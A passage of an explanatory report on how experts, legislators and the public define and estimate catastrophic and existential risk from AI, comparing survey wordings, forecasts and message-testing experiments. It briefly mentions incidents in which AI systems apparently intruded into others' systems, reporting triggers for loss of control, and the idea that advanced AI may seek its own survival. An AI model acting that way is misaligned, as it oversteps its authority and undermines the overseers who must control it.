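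The incidents are more useful for deciding what a lower reporting trigger should look like. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They argue that a law can cover a wide range of events if its reporting requirements are light, and that legislators can save the narrower definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also want agencies to be able to demand details, because existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. The trigger would need careful wording. When Anthropic searched its records for cases like its four earlier incidents, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The second scan identified only the same four incidents as serious. A duty to report every sign of internet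 access would have overwhelmed the state with reports, while a duty to report each confirmed intrusion into someone else's systems would have produced about four.

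## What experts estimate when the outcome is defined differently

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so estimates of how likely one is rely on judgement. Published estimates for the period to 2030 alone range from 0.01% to 21.5%, a factor of more than 2,000. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because researchers asked different people different questions, but readers treat all the answers as estimates of the same thing.

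### The panel of 272

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

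For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The catastrophic level covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm that is hard to quantify, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

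With business as usual, experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competitive racing between developers, and 12.8% for false information. With precautions, the two highest estimates fell to 12% and only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

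These percentages can't be added together to get an overall chance of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, since 1 − 0.9^18 is about 0.85. If the 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap, since an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

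Readers also can't tell how much of each percentage stands for deaths. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one that was easy to quantify, such as financial loss. A global breakdown of trust would reach the top level, as would a million deaths, so the 12.8% for false information is probably not the chance experts give of misleading chatbots killing a million people by 2030. The warning that entries on the same level may not be equivalent therefore applies to the headline results. The top level also includes "existential threat to humanity", so a million deaths and extinction get the same score.

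### Gaps in the scale

California's two thresholds fall on different levels of this scale. Fifty casualties is "substantial" (1 to 99), while $1 billion of property damage is "severe" ($100 million to $10 billion).

The dollar ranges also have a gap. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. Saeri and colleagues originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some kinds of damage already exceed $10 billion every year. They decided against adding a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

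At least one expert expected harm of about this size. In a comment on discrimination, the expert doubted that practical precautions could keep the damage below $20 billion a year. One year's loss at that rate would fall in the gap, but five years' losses would total $100 billion, and the published scale has no rule for adding losses across years. Another expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it.

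The ranking of the risks also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. The severity scale may have left out something they cared about. The difference may also reflect who answered, because only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity, whereas everyone could choose any risk for their top three.

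Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. However, the platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Their own threshold is a million deaths, a thousand times higher, so the agreement only weakly supports their estimates.

The announcement from the University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, listed deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives. Axios opened its article with a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". This wording leaves out outcomes that reach the top level without killing anyone. It also changes what the probability refers to, because the experts estimated the chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them.

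### Three questions about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether wording matters. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. It randomly assigned each participant in this part of the survey one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

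| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. Because the researchers were assigned to the questions at random, the wording most likely explains the difference. Perhaps people find an outcome more believable when the question tells them how it might happen. The 2022 edition of the survey, with far fewer answers, produced the same two medians.

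The 100-year limit made little difference. Either most researchers think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or they paid little attention to the limit.

In a broader question, participants were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, although one would expect a higher figure than for extinction alone, since the category is at least as broad. Participants may have given a lower figure because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes.

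The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Neither is wrong, but comparing the mean from one survey with the median from another can make two groups with similar views seem to disagree widely. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas most results from forecasting tournaments are medians.

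Other writers also tend to describe the outcome differently when they cite the survey. Grey and Segerie report a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, a label that leaves out disempowerment. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) writes that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and outcomes as bad as extinction, but many definitions of catastrophe include far less severe outcomes.

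### A tenth of humanity or nearly everyone

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separated the two outcomes more carefully. They recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. One set of questions used the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. For the other, AI had to cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, so even this "extinction" could have survivors. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

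| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

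AI experts considered the smaller catastrophe four times as likely as extinction by 2100, and superforecasters considered it between five and six times as likely. For 2030, the ratios were about 18 for the experts and about 100 for the superforecasters. The ratio between the two outcomes depends on the deadline, even within a single group.

The danger that superforecasters ranked first also depended on the outcome. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). A donor who asked them for "the biggest catastrophic risk" without defining the term could be told either nuclear weapons or AI.

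The forecasters' priorities differed less than their probability estimates. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. People who disagree greatly about a risk's probability can therefore still agree on where extra money should go, especially if they think a field is underfunded.

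### Why the groups disagree

The tournament's experts were not a random sample. According to figures from the full report quoted in comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement prioritize existential risk. One commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

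*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that part of the difference comes from a general outlook on danger rather than beliefs about AI.

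In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked both groups how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The difference can't come from the outcome or the deadline, which were the same for both groups. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be and may not be typical.

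Field surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning and found two broad outlooks: some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, including their own survival. Reading about these ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them, and the survey can't show which comes first. The response rate was also low, at about 10%.

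About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated. However, the statements did not define how large a "catastrophic" event had to be, so some respondents may also have had a large accident in mind for one statement and extinction for the other.

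### How the forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but by mid-2025 the tournament's organisers could score shorter-term forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the scored questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so the two groups could still have differed in accuracy on AI.

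Forecasts of AI progress have shifted quickly. In the 2022 edition of Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents as a group gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 edition, that date moved up to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, one quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. The review adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, which makes it hard to judge how reliable their estimates are.

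A 13-year shift between two surveys is a reason for caution about low risk estimates that depend on slow progress. Among superforecasters who answered the tournament's final survey, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. If these answers are a fair guide, the groups disagree mostly about what advanced AI would do, not when it will arrive, and better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

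### Changing one thing at a time

A few of these studies keep most things the same while one thing changes, which allows a rough comparison of the causes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI experts, by 2100 | 12% for a tenth of humanity, 3% for extinction | Hadshar |
| Deadline | Superforecasters, deaths of a tenth of humanity | 0.01% by 2030, 2.13% by 2100 | Hadshar |
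| People | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% for sceptics, 20% for the concerned | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Wording | AI authors, extinction or disempowerment | Medians of 5% and 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| Assumption about AGI | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 | Hadshar |
| Precautions | Dangerous capabilities, over five years | 21.5% without, 12% with | Saeri and colleagues |

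In these examples, estimates vary most with who is asked and the deadline, each of which changes the estimate more than a hundredfold. Changing the outcome being estimated makes a fourfold difference here, but it made a hundredfold difference in superforecasters' forecasts to 2030. The comparison of assumptions about AGI is slightly inexact because the organisers defined extinction in the tournament but not in the later survey.

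We can't tell how much of the largest gap comes from the definitions, because the two studies also differed in other ways. For 2030, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% and Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5%, about 60 times as much. The panel's death threshold was 800 times lower, and its members could also count financial and political harm. Saeri and colleagues mention this looser definition as a reason the tournament's figures are lower, and it surely is one. But the panel also consisted of different people, who answered three years later and about one category of risk, and its figure is a mean, while the tournament's is a median.

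*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same difficulty, even though its question was nearly identical to one of Grace and colleagues'. Before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI authors. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference: the audience chose to attend, the question added a condition about "unimpeded" AI development, people picked from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

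### Why "p(doom)" figures cannot be pooled

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Grey and Segerie list figures from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. They warn that many people give no deadline, that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop. Despite this warning, a reader could easily take every figure as an estimate of extinction, because the list comes straight after a survey figure for "extinction risk".

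The original statements were less specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the odds of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Both figures appear in Grey and Segerie's list without those words. If Bengio's "catastrophic" includes extinction, his estimate for extinction alone could be anything up to 20%.

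Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of more than a million deaths by 2030, and another gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2100. The average, 11%, isn't the probability of either event. The two experts may not disagree, since each could accept the other's figure without changing their own. To work out the first expert's estimate of extinction by 2100, we would need to know how likely they think such a disaster is to lead to extinction, and how much extinction risk they see between 2030 and 2100.

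Averaging makes more sense when everyone has answered the same question, but the method still matters. If the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% count equally, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.5%. Forecasters sometimes prefer the geometric mean because one very high answer affects it less. Both results also depend on the organisers' choice to include equal numbers of sceptical and concerned participants.

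Asking the same people about several outcomes is more useful, because readers can then compare the outcomes without also comparing different panels. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes separate questions about a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of humanity, a catastrophe of the same size that AI directly causes, and a smaller AI harm event.

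Even a carefully worded question can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early LEAP report after commenters found an error in how it had presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgements. Estimating a 20% chance of an outcome is different from predicting that experts will estimate 20%, but both forecasts can appear in a results table as 20%.

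## What experiments show about public understanding

Most people never read the definitions that experts and legislators use. They see "catastrophic" or "extinction" in a headline and work out for themselves how much harm it means. Researchers have tested how people judge disasters of different sizes, and whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about other AI risks. They have done much less to test how people interpret the words themselves.

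### How much worse extinction seems

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison of two wars into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. Those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. In Parfit's version, 99% of people died, but Schubert and colleagues chose 80% to make recovery more plausible.

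Of the 213 British participants who reached the second question in the plain version, only 23% thought the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was the bigger one. Schubert and colleagues describe this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups read altered versions, and the table shows the share of each group who gave that answer.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
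|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Survivors go on to a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most of the pattern held in the American sample, although the result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder, only a few sentences long, that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future roughly doubled the share in both countries. Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a blog post about the studies, concludes that laypeople's views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have hardly thought about it.

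But the participants saw extinction and near-extinction side by side, with percentages, so they weren't confusing the two. Most of them cared more about the billions of people who die in either case. An article that blurred the two outcomes would therefore leave out a distinction that is very important to existential risk specialists but of less interest to most of its readers.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everybody in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% among the other participants, presumably because the comparison with the city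 made extinction look bigger.

The comparison didn't change what people wanted done. Both groups then weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3 where positive scores favoured preventing extinction. The averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply an event's probability by its severity. The training lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, but it didn't change people's priorities either.

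This is some of the best evidence that blurred categories do limited harm, at least among the public. If people keep the same priorities after someone points out the difference between a million deaths and eight billion, hiding that difference may not change their priorities much either. This inference is loose, because Coleman and colleagues made the scale clearer and nobody has tested the effect of obscuring it. They also can't rule out that people's beliefs about the risk partly guide their priorities.

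Their surveys show that support for reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether people have to rank it against other issues. In one American sample, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes.

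### Numbness to large numbers

People's concern tends to grow more slowly than the number of victims. According to *Compassion Fade*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and three colleagues found that people value saving a life less when it is part of a larger tragedy. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, a million deaths would feel about 140 times as bad as 50, although the number is 20,000 times as large.

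*Pseudoinefficacy* distinguishes this numbing, in which people value two lives at less than twice as much as one, from a stronger effect called "compassion fade", in which they value two lives less than a single life. Slovic's explanation is that a single victim is easier to picture and pay attention to, and so arouses stronger feelings.

Compassion fade, the stronger effect, has not always replicated. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* found no significant difference in distress, but its participants looked at neutral faces without a story, and their distress was close to the bottom of the scale. These results count against compassion fade but not against numbing, because if an appeal for many people raises no more than an appeal for one, donors are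 still giving less per person as the number grows.

In *The Risks We Dread*, participants rated their fear of events that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, roughly the range that California's and New York's legislators had to choose from. When the victims belonged to their own community, fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 deaths and 100, but did not rise between 100 and 1,000. When the victims were in a distant country, the number of deaths made no significant difference. If people react to AI similarly, a headline about 100 deaths may frighten them about as much as one about 1,000. The 1.4-point estimate is rough, though, with a standard error half that size.

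Numbness may also appear in what people write. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* describes an analysis of news and social media posts in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. Murders could also explain this pattern, because many events with one or two deaths are murders, which make people angry for reasons unrelated to how many people died.

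### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

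Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause each outcome, but the question also mentioned how likely AI was to cause it. They realised that this mixed several things together, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

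If existential headlines are a distraction, people who read them should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how those headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant after correction |
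| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

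Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction hypothesis. After correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but a strict correction also makes real effects easier to miss. The third experiment is a better reason to dismiss the result. It had more participants, who rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, and it found a slightly positive effect. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But the third experiment included no Britons, who made up half of the participants in the second, so it could not have detected a distraction effect that occurs only in Britain.

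Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Whichever headlines they had read, they rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate ones and thought AI less capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. This is surprising, since existential harm can mean the end of humanity, but it fits the research on numbness.

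Reading a few stories about extinction probably does not make people care less about biased algorithms or misinformation. The experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do, because each participant read five headlines on one occasion. They also measured attitudes, whereas many people who worry about distraction are concerned about money, news space and legislators' time. These resources are limited, so a newspaper that leads with extinction can't also lead with biased hiring software, even if its readers rate both dangers highly. An experiment on resources would have to make participants trade one danger off against the other.

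Hoes and Gilardi use "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably. In their abstract, they call the same headlines existential risk narratives and describe them as portraying AI as "a catastrophic risk." This doesn't affect their test of whether the headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms, but it limits what the results can show about the categories. Participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, so people did distinguish those two. An AI-assisted attack that kills 60 people doesn't clearly belong in either group, although the risk of it would count as catastrophic under California's law.

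### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did include a category in between. It tested messages about weapons of mass destruction separately from messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation of AI, including its most extreme risks, and were looking for messages that would build that demand.

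An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

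Existential risk came last among the six themes, but the scores are relative, so it may still have moved some people. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down the average. One mental health message, written in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist, did so badly that removing it raised the theme to a neutral score.

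Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explains reactions to AI. The success of messages about children does fit Slovic's account of individual victims, since focus groups kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

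Their results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous without making them want to do anything about it. A campaigner who wants signatures has a reason to talk about jobs, but that is not evidence that talking about extinction reduces concern about jobs.

Some people also reject a warning because it mentions extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, as with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed, then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those in the new sample who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more and 23% said AI would not cause extinction. Some of those who doubted extinction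 still wanted safeguards against other harms from AI. A statement about severe harm might have persuaded them, but Rethink Priorities did not test one and says it is unclear how the two statements would compare.

### What people name without prompting

Pollsters can avoid suggesting an answer by asking an open question. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents most often named climate change (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). Only 9% mentioned AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that listed AI or robots as an option, about 17% chose it.

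Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when someone else mentions it, or may worry about sounding silly. The gap is more striking because most other dangers were named more often in the open question than chosen from YouGov's list. Climate change, for instance, got 58% in the open question but 38% from the list, perhaps because YouGov's respondents tended to choose two dangers instead of three.

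The answers may also show people using the word "extinction" loosely. Elsey and Moss needed categories for terrorism, pollution, and complaints about particular politicians or parties. Some of these could contribute to extinction indirectly, but some respondents were probably listing what worried them most, without asking whether it could kill everybody.

Awareness of AI as a possible cause has probably grown since then, at least in the United States. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks answers to a similar open question in samples of 300 Americans. The share naming AI, robots or computers among their three answers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With such small samples, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be. The organisation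 suspects that faster AI progress and news about rogue AI agents caused the latest increase.

Calling people "aware" overstates what the question measures. A reader discussing the December figures pointed out that somebody may know the arguments about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. A person may also put AI first while thinking extinction almost impossible. The Existential Risk Observatory doubted that either problem had much effect, though it called its own method rough and said the 24% was not very meaningful by itself. The title of its latest post also refers to "xrisk", short for existential risk, but the survey asked only about extinction, so somebody who fears a permanent AI-backed dictatorship and expects humanity to survive it would have no reason to mention AI.

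### An evening at Harvard

Direct argument can change some people's minds, at least briefly. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

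When estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, most people (61%) stayed in the same probability band, 33% moved up and 7% moved down. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. People who had heard little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate; nine of the 15 did, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

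This self-selected audience was already worried, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before the event began. The same wording had 70% support among US voters in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Their question also combined extinction and disempowerment, so the study can't show which outcome people had come to fear more.

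### The missing label experiment

A brief search found no experiment that gives all participants the same description of an AI danger and varies only the label. Coleman and colleagues do, however, cite a 2022 working paper by Martínez and Winter on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk".

Rethink Priorities came closest, in a study of how much people like the names and ideas of effective altruism. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* describes a survey of about 2,100 Americans, including a group of 710 who saw names together with descriptions. Everyone in this group saw the same description of a field that tries to reduce threats that "place civilization at risk", but the field was randomly named either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction".

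That is the right method, but participants rated only how much they liked the field. Someone can like the name "global catastrophic risk reduction" without thinking the risks are larger, smaller or more urgent. The group of 710 was also split between the two names, leaving roughly 355 people for each, and Rethink Priorities warns that its samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences. It reports that the catastrophic version was relatively popular overall. In the forum thread *Long termism vs existential risk*, one commenter describes an earlier Rethink Priorities test in which "global catastrophic risk" also did better than "existential risk", but another looked for the results and couldn't find them.

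Another part of the same research varied the whole description of a cause. People generally preferred moderate descriptions to more controversial ones, but they liked pandemic preparedness about equally well when its description mentioned diseases that could threaten "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities thinks COVID-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist, so the pandemic results may not carry over to AI.

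A better experiment would give all participants the same short news report about an AI model that could help someone release a pathogen, but randomly vary whether the report calls this an "extinction risk", an "existential risk", a "catastrophic risk" or a "mass-casualty risk". Half the participants in each group would also read that experts think the most likely outcome is about 1,000 deaths, with a small chance of far worse. All four labels would be open to interpretation without this estimate, and none would be strictly false even when it was included.

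Participants would first estimate how many people would probably die, which would show what each label means to them. They would then rate how likely the event was, rank it against other dangers, say whether the government should block the model, and divide a small sum of real money between charities. If the labels changed the answers only when the report gave no number, journalists and officials could fix the problem by adding one, as some coverage of Anthropic's draft bill did. If the labels still changed rankings and donations when everybody had the same number, that would be good evidence that the words distort priorities.

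The experiment would be affordable. Suppose the labels shift a five-point rating by 0.25 points, about as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, and individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.2 points. Researchers would then need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two labels. Checking whether the number removes the effect would take twice as many per group, or roughly 5,800 people across the eight groups, just over half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Grant officers and legislative staff would be more informative participants than the public, because their misunderstandings can affect budgets and laws, but researchers are unlikely to recruit 5,800 of them.

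## Where the money goes and under what name

The main funders of work on AI risk don't publish casualty thresholds. They describe their programmes in broad terms and decide grant by grant, so outsiders can usually see what a funder paid for but not how large a disaster the funder had in mind.

The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as a danger that could cause people severe "or even irreversible" harm worldwide, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Humanity could recover from that, but "irreversible" suggests that the category also includes existential catastrophes.

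*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. These totals depend on what is included. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of public information, combines two of Coefficient's funds and puts its AI safety giving for 2025 at about $400 million.

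Coefficient also funds some work on AI risks outside its catastrophic risk programmes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million funding call on AI and global health, particularly the risks and benefits for people in poorer countries.

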